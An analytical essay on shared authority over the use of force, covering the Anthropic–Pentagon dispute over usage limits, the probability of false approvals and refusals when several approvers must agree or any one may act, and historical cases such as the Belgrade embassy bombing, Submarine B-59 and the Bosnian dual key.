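Anthropic's best argument is that it understands how its own models behave and fail, which Amodei told the Pentagon was the basis for the limits. He said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, where a mistake can kill people. An arms manufacturer would similarly be right to warn against firing a missile in heavy rain. Still, the Pentagon knows far more than Anthropic about how it would use a weapon, and it runs its own tests. A limit based on unreliability should also end once tests show that a model is reliable.

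Anthropic defended the limit on surveillance on different grounds, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model would make this problem worse. NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance does not address this concern, which is about surveillance the law permits.

"All lawful uses" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the Pentagon writes the directive on autonomous weapons and can revise it. The Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had not legislated on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be. The argument from democracy therefore supports having Congress set the limits much more strongly than it supports letting the department that wants to use the model decide alone.

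Freedom of contract should be the least contentious point. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another. Anthropic challenged the punishment. If a company can lose unrelated customers for refusing two military uses, few companies will dare to refuse. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could bear such a loss, since it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, but a small supplier might not survive one.

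### Settling limits before the fighting starts

Suppliers and armed forces can settle many of these disagreements before an operation. In joint tests, Anthropic's engineers could suggest situations in which they expect a model to fail, and officers could supply realistic missions. At present the Pentagon evaluates new Claude models, and Anthropic only responds to its feedback and requests. NSPM-11 provides for joint exercises in which government and company teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, but the stated purpose of these exercises is to secure the technology against theft and other threats. Agencies would have to widen them to cover unreliable target identification or unexpected refusals.

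Advance notice of limits would answer much of the reliability argument. Before each new version goes into service, the supplier would list the tasks that the model refuses or does badly, with test results. Planners could then plan around refusals as they do around the range of a missile, though they would still need a fallback for unexpected ones. The contract could also require the supplier to keep supporting an installed model for six months after it decides to withdraw, so that nobody loses the tool in the middle of an operation. The company could still refuse future work.

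Using several suppliers protects the state better than trying to make one supplier obedient. NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from multiple vendors. But a replacement model only helps if staff have already tested it in the same software and practised with it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests switching was not easy.

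Having several suppliers also weakens any limit that one of them sets. If each of four companies had a 70% chance of refusing some use, and they decided independently, the Pentagon would still find a willing supplier about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). In practice their decisions would not be independent, because each would know that a rival could take the contract. The Pentagon could take a refused task to another company's model, just as a coalition headquarters gives a refused target to another country's jet. A supplier that refused would stay out of the operation but would not prevent it, unless its rivals also refused or Congress made the limit law.

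## When does adding an approver reduce mistakes?

A single refusal is certain to stop an action only if everyone must approve it. A Minuteman launch needs both officers to turn their keys, but the Pentagon needs only one AI company that is willing to work with it.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared two ways for firms and government bureaus to approve projects. Approvers work in series if a proposal must get past all of them, and in parallel if it needs to get past only one. Adding an approver in series reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. Adding one in parallel does the reverse.

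### How many must agree

All the error rates and delays in the examples below are illustrations, not measurements of real approvers.

Suppose two officers each approve 10% of bad strike proposals and refuse 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of bad proposals and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of good ones get through, so false approvals fall from 10% to 1% but false refusals rise from 10% to 19%.

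Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a formula for a committee of any size. If each of *n* members approves a proposal with probability *p*, and at least *k* of them must approve, the chance that it passes is

Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. If everyone must approve, this reduces to *p*^*n*. If any one member may approve, it becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the example, *p* is 0.1 for a bad proposal and 0.9 for a good one.

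| Who must approve | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A single officer | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two | 19% | 1% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three officers does better than relying on a single officer on both counts. It also takes three people and gives no single state a veto.

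The value of requiring a second approver depends partly on how good the proposals are. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are bad. One officer would approve 5 of the bad ones. A second would on average stop 4.5 of those 5, but would also refuse about 86 good proposals that the first had approved. Adding the second officer is worthwhile only if a bad strike does more than 19 times as much harm as losing a good one. Striking a school is probably that much worse than bombing a depot a day late. The case for a second approver is much less clear when refusing a good proposal means failing to shoot down an incoming missile.

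If half the proposals were bad, the ratio would be 1 instead of 19. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that an organisation should require more approvals when it faces worse proposals. So the case for a second approver weakens as agents get better at proposing targets, unless each remaining mistake does enough harm to offset the fall in bad proposals.

The model assumes that approvers want the same thing and differ only in their judgement, but allies also differ in their laws and interests. An officer who refuses a target because his country's rules forbid it has not made a mistake, so a coalition cannot treat every extra refusal from an added approver as a mistake.

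### Mistakes that approvers share

The fall from 10% to 1% depends on the two officers making mistakes independently. They will often make the same mistake, because they look at the same image or query the same database.

Suppose that half of their judgements rest on one common picture, so that in those cases they are right or wrong together, and that the other half are independent. Two approvers in series then falsely approve

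0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1² = 5.5%

of bad proposals. A third approver lowers this only to 5.05%, and no number of further approvers can bring it below 5%. False refusals keep rising, from 14.5% with two approvers to about 18.6% with three. The third approver therefore prevents very few mistakes and blocks many more good proposals.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The Americans had meant to hit the headquarters of Yugoslavia's military procurement agency, about 300 metres away.

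An American envoy explained the error to the Chinese government the following month, in a statement published as Pickering (1999), *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*. The CIA had the target agency's street address but no coordinates. An intelligence officer took the street numbers of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile away, drew parallel lines across the map to the agency's street, and wrongly assumed that the numbers ran the same way on both streets. Soldiers use this method to find their rough position on the ground, but it is far too imprecise for aiming a bomb.

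Several later checks could have caught the mistake. One compared the target with a list of buildings that NATO must not hit, but that list and the target databases still had the embassy's address from before it moved in 1996. Pickering said these databases were "not independently constructed", so the same outdated entry appeared in each. At the American headquarters in Europe, reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had put into the database. Tenet, the director of the CIA, called this a "circular process" in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

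Senior officers checked whether the target was legitimate, how valuable it was and what else the bombs might damage. According to Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, approvers normally assumed that somebody had already located a target correctly. Their approvals therefore did almost nothing to check its location, however many of them signed.

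The most useful independent check came from an intelligence officer who had no part in the approval process. He had heard about the target by chance and remembered seeing a few years earlier that the agency was a block away. Three days before the strike, he phoned the task force in Naples with his doubts, then left for a training course. When he got back on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list, and by the time he reached someone in Naples, the aircraft was on its way. Tenet says the staff in Europe thought he meant that the building belonged to the agency but might not be its headquarters.

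China at first rejected this explanation, arguing that American weapons were too advanced for an accident, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). But a precise bomb hits whatever is at the coordinates it receives, even if they are wrong. The account comes from the government that dropped the bombs, but its most useful details, such as the circular check, are embarrassing, so that government had little reason to invent them.

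Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, said that this was the only target out of about 900 that planners had placed in the wrong building. Pickering said that people had not questioned the location partly because so many earlier ones had been correct, which resembles the automation bias that people develop when machines are reliable.

Another approver using the same databases would not have helped. Checking a telephone book, which listed the embassy's new address, could have revealed the mistake, as could calling any of the American diplomats who had visited the building. Hamre also thought that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had stated how the analyst found it, which would have required only one extra line and no extra approver.

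### Allies who use the same model

AI could be a new source of shared mistakes among allies. Suppose officers in three countries each ask a model whether a building in a satellite image is a barracks. If they all use the same model and the same image, any mistake the model makes will reach all three. Their governments may each have a veto while relying on a single assessment of the building.

Using a different company's model removes one shared cause of error, and using a different image removes another. The officers could still make the same mistake, because two companies may have trained their models on similar pictures, and two satellites may photograph the same misleading roof. The allies would do better if at least one officer checked a source that no model had selected for her, such as a local map or a diplomat who knows the street.

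Allies could estimate how much of their error is shared by planting proposals that they know to be bad, as supervisors can do to test a single approver. Let *e* be the share of planted proposals that each country approves, and *b* the share that both approve. In the simple model used here, the shared part of their judgement is

*s* = (*b* − *e*²) / (*e* − *e*²)

If each country approves 10% of the bad proposals and 1% are approved by both, their mistakes are independent and *s* is zero. If 5.5% are approved by both, *s* is one half. With 200 planted bad proposals, both countries would approve about 2 in the first case and about 11 in the second, a difference large enough to notice.

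Lowering *s* often reduces mistakes more than adding another ally does. In the example, making the second approver fully independent would cut false approvals from 5.5% to 1%, whereas adding a third who shared the same picture would cut them by less than half a percentage point. But independence has drawbacks, because allies share data and software partly to save money and to work together quickly.

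### When each approver relies on the other

Approvers may also check less carefully because they know that somebody else is checking. Suppose again that two officers share half of their judgements. If each officer's error rate rises from 10% to *e*, together they falsely approve 0.5*e* + 0.5*e*² of bad proposals. Once *e* exceeds about 17%, this is more than 10%, so the two relaxed approvers let through more bad proposals than one careful approver alone. If their mistakes were independent, their error rates could rise to about 32% before this happened.

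Experimental evidence suggests that sharing a task can reduce people's effort enough to cancel the benefit of working as a team. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants watched for failures in an automated system. Those who shared the task and expected no feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the combined results of a team were no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals.

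Applying that 25% drop to the officers gives a similar result. An officer who catches 90% of bad proposals alone would catch 67.5% when she shares the task, and miss 32.5%. Two such officers, with independent mistakes, would both approve about 10.6% of bad proposals, slightly more than the 10% that one officer would approve alone. People who approve strikes have far more at stake than participants in a laboratory, so the drop might be smaller. On the other hand, an officer in one country rarely learns whether her counterpart in another was careless.

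Sah and Stiglitz show that when two checkers must both approve a proposal, each should set a lower standard than if either could approve it alone, because the other will also check it. Otherwise, the two checks together would refuse too many sound proposals. But if each approver overestimates how strict the other is, both will set their standards too low, and this mistake is easy to make when they work for different governments.

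The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument about adding people for safety in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which he wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials were rushing to put more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure in three ways:

- The guards may fail together, for example because an extra guard is himself a thief (common-mode error).
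- Each may leave the work to the others (social shirking).
- Managers who feel safer may take greater risks (overcompensation).

In joint strikes, adding approvers can make the person proposing targets less selective. A commander who knows that two allies will review his target list may include doubtful targets that he would have dropped if the decision were his alone. The approvers then face worse proposals, and more bad ones get through even if they check as carefully as before.

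Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the effect follows from its assumptions, but not how common it is. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's arguments show only that officials must think carefully about numbers, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. He is right, and the same applies to approvers. Having two careful officers with separate information is much better than relying on one careful officer, although having two careless officers may be worse.

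### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American army helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes at least four checks that failed.

The pilots first queried the helicopters electronically and said they got no identification. Each then flew past once to look, but was unlikely to see the markings at that speed and distance. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not positively identify them. According to *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), the wingman said only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

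A radar aircraft was also controlling flights in the area. Its crew knew that Black Hawks were there, and the fighter pilots told them twice that they could not identify the helicopters electronically, but nobody mentioned the Black Hawks. A command team on the same aircraft had the authority to stop the attack. The pilots did not report the helicopters to this team, although they were under orders to report unknown aircraft to it and the operations director had repeated the order about a week earlier. Air Force investigators believed that the team knew about the encounter anyway, in which case it could have intervened but did not.

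Reduced effort explains only part of this. The wingman did look, and the more serious failure was that his silence was taken as agreement. A rule that he had to say "Hind" or "I cannot tell" before anyone fired would have revealed that he had not confirmed the identification. For joint strikes, the equivalent rule would make each approver record her own finding before she sees anyone else's, and would treat "I could not check" as a refusal. The experiment on monitoring suggests that she should also be told afterwards how well she did.

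The Pentagon made hundreds of changes after the shootdown. One put the times of Black Hawk flights into the daily orders for aircrews. Like the telephone book in Belgrade, this gave independent information to people who were already making the decision.

### Waiting for two answers

Extra approvers also take time. If each takes 10 minutes on average and the second starts only when the first has finished, two approvals take 20 minutes on average. An organisation can ask both at once, but it still has to wait for the slower answer. Suppose the delays are exponentially distributed, meaning someone who hasn't answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as she was in the first. On average, the quicker approver answers after 5 minutes and the other 10 minutes later, so two approvals take 15 minutes.

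In a fast-moving operation, the average matters less than the chance that every answer arrives in time:

| Time available | One approver | Two asked together | Two in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% | 15% | 9% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 40% | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 90% | 80% |

If silence counts as refusal, a short time limit causes good proposals to be refused because approvers don't answer in time. When two approvers are asked at the same time and have 10 minutes to respond, only 40% of proposals get both answers. Each approver also wrongly refuses 10% of the good ones, so only about 32% of good proposals go ahead. This hardly matters when the target is a depot, because the planners can ask again tomorrow, but most approvals to strike a launcher that is about to fire will come too late.

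Commanders who keep losing good targets this way may ask for the opposite rule, under which a strike goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. Sah and Stiglitz point out that requiring everyone's approval is the same as giving everyone a veto if communication takes no time or effort, but the two rules differ greatly when time is short. Under the veto rule, a bad proposal goes ahead unless at least one approver spots the problem and answers within the 10 minutes. In the example, about 19% of bad proposals go ahead under this rule, compared with 0.4% when silence means refusal. The change moves both approvers from in the loop to on the loop, even though it looks like a minor adjustment to procedure.

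The host state can instead approve a class of targets in advance (pre-delegation), but then it no longer checks each one. In the example, the false approval rate returns to 10%, the same as with one approver, even though two governments have formally consented.

In many cases, it is better to give each organisation two duty officers and let whichever is free first decide. Each organisation then answers in 5 minutes on average, and two organisations asked at the same time take an average of 7.5 minutes instead of 15. The error rates stay at 1% and 19%, as long as nobody is allowed to take a refused proposal to the second officer.

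A different design openly breaks that condition by letting either of two officers approve for each organisation, while still requiring both organisations to approve. This mixture of series and parallel approval gives 3.6% false approvals and 2% false refusals, both lower than with a single approver. It needs up to four people for each proposal, and the gain shrinks if they all rely on the same information. Sah and Stiglitz suspect that organisations often keep simpler structures because a complicated one that suits current proposals may work badly for future ones.

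### When any one party can act alone

So far, adding an organisation has meant adding a check. It can instead add another chance for somebody to act. Suppose five allied agencies each have an AI agent inside a network that a militant group uses, and any of them could order its agent to shut the network down. A hospital depends on the same network, so a shutdown would be a mistake. If each agency independently has a 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one of them shuts it down is

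1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if nobody is malicious or unusually careless. The most optimistic agency decides for all five, and it is more likely to be wrong when there are more agencies. With ten, the chance is 65%. If AI agents let more states and companies break into networks, that chance will grow.

Shared mistakes do a lot of damage when every approver must agree, but they reduce the risk when any one agency can act alone. If the five agencies shared half of their judgements, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would fall from 41% to about 25%, because all five would hold back more often.

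An agency can also resist the curse by asking why the others have not acted. Suppose it first thought a shutdown equally likely to be right or wrong, and now favours the shutdown, but the other four agencies, with equally good information, have decided against it. If all five are as reliable as in the example, the odds are 729 to 1 that the shutdown is wrong. The agency should be less certain that it is wrong if the others simply lacked time or legal authority, since their inaction would then be weak evidence of their judgement. Sah and Stiglitz similarly find that firms working in parallel do best to set a stricter standard, because other firms have already rejected some of the projects they see.

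Giving each agency a veto counters the curse more strongly. If all five agencies must agree, the chance of a wrongful shutdown falls to 0.001%, but they would block a good shutdown 41% of the time. If only three of the five must agree, the chance of each error is about 0.9%.

The majority rule is therefore better when a missed opportunity is about as harmful as a mistaken attack. A veto makes more sense when the damage is irreversible or falls on people outside the group, such as the hospital's patients. It also suits cases in which the agencies can try again, because a refusal then only delays action. A veto is a poor rule for urgent defence, and a state can abuse it to protect a friend or extract a favour.

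A veto also has to stop the action itself. A red card only lets a country keep its own jets out of a strike, which other countries can still carry out. For the network, the agencies could use Shamir's secret sharing to split the only password, so that none of them could log in alone. If each agency already has its own access, splitting a password won't prevent this, and the veto depends on each agency keeping a promise to ask the others first.

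## Has shared authority restrained escalation or made it worse?

Whether a second authority calms a crisis depends on how the opponent responds as well as on how often that authority makes mistakes. An opponent who sees two partners hesitate can use the time they spend agreeing to advance or take hostages.

Defenders of shared authority argue that a second party may know something the first does not, and that it can refuse. Asking it also takes time, during which people may discover that an alarm was false.

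Critics answer that the delay can cause escalation. A limited response may come too late to work, leaving a choice between a larger one and none. An opponent may notice that the partners disagree and test what they will tolerate, or may get a threat from one and reassurance from the other. Leaders who expect approval to come too late may also give it in advance, which removes the check when a mistake would be worst.

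### Always and never

The fear of late approval is most acute with nuclear weapons. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, described an "always/never dilemma" to a US Senate committee. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Too many safeguards can also be dangerous, because an enemy who thinks that a clever first strike would disable the weapons has a strong reason to strike early. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, adds the requirement that civilians should control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others.

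President Eisenhower favoured "always". Under instructions based on an authorisation of 22 May 1957, American forces could use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President". He wrote parts of the policy himself. From his presidency to Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

A president who pre-delegates launch authority can make the conditions as narrow as he likes and take back control once communications return. An enemy also gains less by killing him. But a commander who may act without the president needs everything required to launch, so pre-delegation would not work with a coded lock that only Washington can open. The commander must also be able to give an order that looks legitimate to everyone below him, whether or not it is.

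Generals may interpret their permission broadly. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, and he did not mention asking the president first.

Orders written in advance can also be too blunt. By 1968, a US plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. It could apparently have destroyed a country that had not attacked anyone. President Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders respond against only one of the two countries, and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

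Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to lower commanders early in a crisis. The American record can't confirm or refute this. No general misused his authority, but the circumstances in which he could have used it never arose.

Slow approval can lead to pre-delegation even when a single government decides, as it did under Eisenhower, who needed only his own approval. Requiring an ally's consent would have added to the delay. It would also have given the ally a say in a decision that mattered greatly to it, since nuclear air-defence missiles would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Notes of a June 1958 meeting record that Eisenhower raised the weakness of coalitions while discussing authority to fire these missiles. The more governments must agree, the more tempting it is to authorise force in advance, and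 the less each government can do when force is about to be used.

### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of a second person preventing nuclear war comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. The National Interest's *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* tells the popular version, in which Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered a launch, the rules required his officers to agree unanimously, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, as saying in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world".

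The evidence is thinner than that, and it points to a different mechanism. The National Security Archive has published Arkhipov's only known public account, a 1997 talk in Moscow. The submarine had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired cannon. Savitsky, blinded and shocked, could not understand what was happening. After a couple of minutes, Arkhipov said, "it became clear" that the aircraft had fired past the submarine. He mentioned a nuclear torpedo only when quoting a newspaper headline, and he didn't mention playing any part himself.

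Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, gave a fuller version in 2012. He said Savitsky thought the war had started, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

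Ketov was not aboard, and none of the crew members who later supported parts of his story had seen the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had seen it, but he was giving an official version of events and resented press reports that he thought defamed Soviet officers. His silence about himself is therefore only weak evidence that he did nothing.

If Ketov is right, Arkhipov provided information, the blocked stairway left time to use it, and nobody voted. The rule requiring unanimity is also hard to reconcile with the Archive's comment that a captain at war was certainly authorised to use his weapons.

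Without Arkhipov, Savitsky might still have worked out whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it while he waited for the stairway to clear. But Arkhipov suggested that if the captain had dived at once, nobody underwater would have asked that question. A launch would therefore probably have been more likely without a second officer on the tower, though nobody can say how likely. The two men served in the same navy, so the episode supports having a second person check a decision but provides little evidence about requiring a second government's approval.

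### Two keys over Bosnia

In Bosnia, the UN and NATO did have to agree. UN peacekeepers were trying to deliver aid and protect six "safe areas", including Sarajevo, Gorazde and Srebrenica, which Bosnian Serb forces were shelling or besieging. NATO had aircraft overhead. The main record is the UN's 1999 examination of its own conduct, the *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35*.

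NATO approved the dual key on 9 August 1993. The UN secretary-general had to authorise the first use of air power, and every air strike needed the agreement of both the UN's force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe.

In *International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), the transcript of a conference in The Hague, officials who were involved give different accounts of how the dual key began. David Hannay, Britain's former UN ambassador, says nobody, including the United States, objected to the principle that the UN must ask for strikes. Jenonne Walker, a former American official, says Washington never agreed to a dual key. She remembers listening on an open line as the British ambassador to NATO proposed it, and shouting "No, no, no!" to her own ambassador.

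The UN had good reason to want a veto, because its lightly armed soldiers were scattered across Serb-held territory, where they could easily become hostages, and its aid convoys needed Serb permission to pass. It therefore preferred "close air support", which meant hitting forces while they were attacking peacekeepers. NATO was readier to use "air strikes" on more distant targets to change Serb behaviour. General Rupert Smith, who commanded the UN force in Bosnia in 1995, told the conference that any staff college would throw out an officer who proposed putting two forces under different political control in the same space.

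The arrangement still worked at first. In February 1994, after a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, the UN asked NATO to threaten air strikes. NATO gave both sides ten days to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city or place them under UN control. Most of the weapons moved, and the shelling fell sharply. The two organisations had taken a common position, and Yasushi Akashi, the UN's special representative, used NATO's threat in his negotiations. Hannay points out that the Serbs gave way before the military procedure was tested.

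The procedure did worse when someone had to use it. On 12 March the UN force asked for aircraft against a tank that was shelling Bihac, another safe area, and approval took so long that none attacked. At the end of the month Serb forces began an offensive against Gorazde:

1. On 10 April American aircraft bombed a Serb artillery command post. The shelling stopped, and the Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, threatened to kill UN personnel.
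2. The shelling resumed the next day. NATO attacked again, and the shelling stopped again.
3. On 14 April the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage.
4. On 16 April a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft while it was trying to attack tanks. NATO officers complained that the UN had asked the pilot to pass over the target several times to confirm that the tank was attacking.

NATO's southern commander then refused to approve further attacks on tactical targets, such as single tanks, and would consider only strategic ones. The UN commander in Bosnia, General Michael Rose, had opposed strategic strikes from the start. Each organisation could now veto the kind of force the other was willing to use. This is the clearest example of shared authority eliminating a limited response, although it would not have happened without the loss of an aircraft.

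On 22 April NATO threatened wider strikes, and the Serb advance stopped. By then Serb forces held about 15% of the presumed safe area. According to the United Nations, its officials concluded that the Serbs had advanced in steps, pausing each time to see whether NATO would attack. This is good evidence that the Serbs were probing, but an opponent could probe a single hesitant authority in the same way.

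Approving force could also make things worse. On 25 May 1995, after the Serbs ignored a deadline to hand over heavy weapons around Sarajevo, Akashi authorised an attack on ammunition bunkers near Pale. The Serbs then shelled Tuzla, where one round killed 71 people. After a second attack the next day, more than 400 UN personnel were hostages or trapped in Serb-held territory. The UN had been right about the danger to its people, but Peter Galbraith, then the American ambassador to Croatia, had urged Akashi to move them out of reach before any bombing. Galbraith said at the conference that he still did not understand why this had not happened.

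### Srebrenica

In July 1995 Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, where a Dutch battalion was serving under the UN.

| July 1995 | On the ground | Air support |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A Serb tank hits a Dutch observation post | The Dutch commander asks for it. The UN's chief of staff in Sarajevo discourages the request |
| 8 | The Serbs overrun the post | The commander appears to ask again, with the same result |
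| 9 | The Serbs come within a kilometre of the town and hold 30 Dutch soldiers | UN headquarters in Zagreb gets its first written request and threatens to use aircraft |
| 10 | A Serb tank fires on a Dutch recovery vehicle | The UN puts off using aircraft |
| 11 | The Serbs take the town | NATO aircraft attack, and the Dutch defence minister asks for a halt |

Serb forces then murdered thousands of Bosniak men and boys.

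The early requests for air support never got past the UN officers in Sarajevo, so NATO's key did not block them. On 9 July an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no request, which was technically true. The chief of staff had discouraged the requests because he thought the UN's very restrictive conditions for using aircraft had not been met. He was Dutch, as were two of his superiors who apparently agreed with him. The delay therefore came partly from the number of layers within the UN itself.

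The troops' own government acted as an additional authority over the use of force. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, called for air support to stop because it endangered his country's soldiers. He later said that air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas if anyone had applied the threat systematically, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's report on the conference (2015).

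The participants, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum records, agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response.

The delay probably encouraged the attackers. Serb documents suggest that the attackers began with limited aims and decided to take the whole enclave only after they advanced more easily than expected. Serb officials later told the UN the same. UN military observers had warned on 9 July that the Serbs might be expanding their aims because the UN had hardly responded.

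That day the UN threatened air attacks if the Serbs attacked a Dutch blocking position south of the town. The Serbs then tried to go round it, and the UN thinks they may have concluded from the threat that aircraft would protect only UN soldiers.

The outcome under a single authority would have depended on which one held it. The UN alone would probably have used less force. NATO alone might have attacked sooner, but Britain and France had thousands of soldiers among the peacekeepers and shared the UN's fear for them. Removing the UN's key would have moved much of the argument inside NATO. Bombing on 6 July could plausibly have stopped a force with limited aims, since the bombs at Gorazde had stopped the shelling for a while. It could also plausibly have led the Serbs to take hostages sooner. By the evening of 9 July, even the Dutch commander, who had asked for aircraft, doubted that they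 could silence all the Serb artillery.

In August 1995 the UN transferred its key to its military commanders on the ground, and Walker says the system then began to work better. Both organisations still had to agree, but fewer people on the UN side had to approve. Moving the decision to a lower level cannot fully explain the improvement. Akashi had already delegated his authority over close air support to the UN's force commander on 9 July, yet no aircraft attacked the next day. By late August General Smith held the key, and he made sure that British troops had left Gorazde before he authorised air strikes, which made the decision easier because fewer troops could be taken hostage.

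### The runway at Pristina

The dispute at Pristina airport better supports the veto. On 12 June 1999, as NATO troops were entering Kosovo, about 200 Russian soldiers drove in from Bosnia and reached the airport first. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander, wanted to block the runways to stop Russia from flying in more troops. General Mike Jackson, the British officer who led the NATO force in Kosovo, refused, and recalled telling Clark that he would not start a third world war for him. The British and American military chiefs then spoke, and Washington did not insist on the order.

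Jackson belonged to NATO's chain of command, but he could also appeal to London. His refusal gave the two governments time to talk, and the delay did little harm because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria denied Russia use of their airspace. Russia and NATO agreed within a week on a role for Russian troops.

If Clark had been able to enforce his order, NATO vehicles would probably have blocked the runway. The Russian response is much harder to judge. The Russians might have protested and stayed put, as Clark's supporters could reasonably argue, or a nervous soldier might have fired. Even a shooting at the airport would have been far from a world war. Jackson's refusal removed a real risk of a clash, but nobody can show that it prevented a larger conflict.

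### What the records leave out

These cases are too few to show whether shared authority usually helps, and they are not a fair sample. Massacres lead to inquiries, but an officer who talks a colleague out of a bad idea may leave no record. The Soviet submarine commanders, for example, tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years.

Suppose second authorities calm 20 crises and worsen 5. If historians learn of one in ten of the calmed crises and four in five of the worsened ones, they will know of two successes and four failures. Shared authority will look harmful even though it helped four times as often as it hurt. The record can also be biased in favour of shared authority, because people like to retell near misses that have a hero.

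Scott Sagan, who warned about adding guards at nuclear sites, has called a related difficulty "the catch 22 of close calls" (quoted by the Hudson Institute). When a false alarm does not lead to a launch, some people conclude that the safeguards work and others that they nearly failed, and both readings fit B-59.

A better study would start from requests to use force instead of from famous outcomes. For Bosnia, researchers could list every request for aircraft from 1993 to 1995, who delayed or refused it, and what the Serbs did next. They would still miss cases where officers didn't ask because they expected a refusal, and some undocumented requests. The UN could not establish whether the Dutch had asked for aircraft again on the morning of 10 July 1995, because it found no written record and several senior officers did not remember a request.

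### When machines shorten the time

Arkhipov needed a couple of minutes to see what the Americans were doing. A second authority may have less time than that in a computer network. Feaver and Geers argued in 2017 that an attack often does its damage before commanders can collect evidence, so they may need to automate the authority to respond, because even pre-delegating it to a person may be too slow. They considered some automation inevitable, especially in defence.

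They also gave reasons for caution. Attackers are often hard to identify, the effects of a network attack are often temporary, and such operations usually move at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can notice them. AI agents have weakened the last reason, since the model in the 2025 espionage campaign worked much faster than people could.

Shorter decision times make leaders more likely both to use force by mistake and to fail to use it when they should. Writing about nuclear war, the Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that a president under intense time pressure may launch at a false alarm or fail to respond to a real attack, particularly if he thinks his only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing. It proposes also giving him the option to "decide under attack". If AI leaves leaders less time, a second approver who has no new information will use up some of it, and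 the pressure to delegate the decision in advance will grow.

Automation could also make probing easier. In 1993 the UN's force commander in the former Yugoslavia wanted to keep his criteria for using aircraft vague, because publishing them could lead the warring parties to stay just below the threshold. Software that responds at a fixed threshold has the same weakness even if the threshold is secret, since an opponent can find it by sending cheap drones or attempting minor intrusions until the software responds. If a response requires two allies' systems to both react, the opponent can avoid it by staying below the higher threshold.

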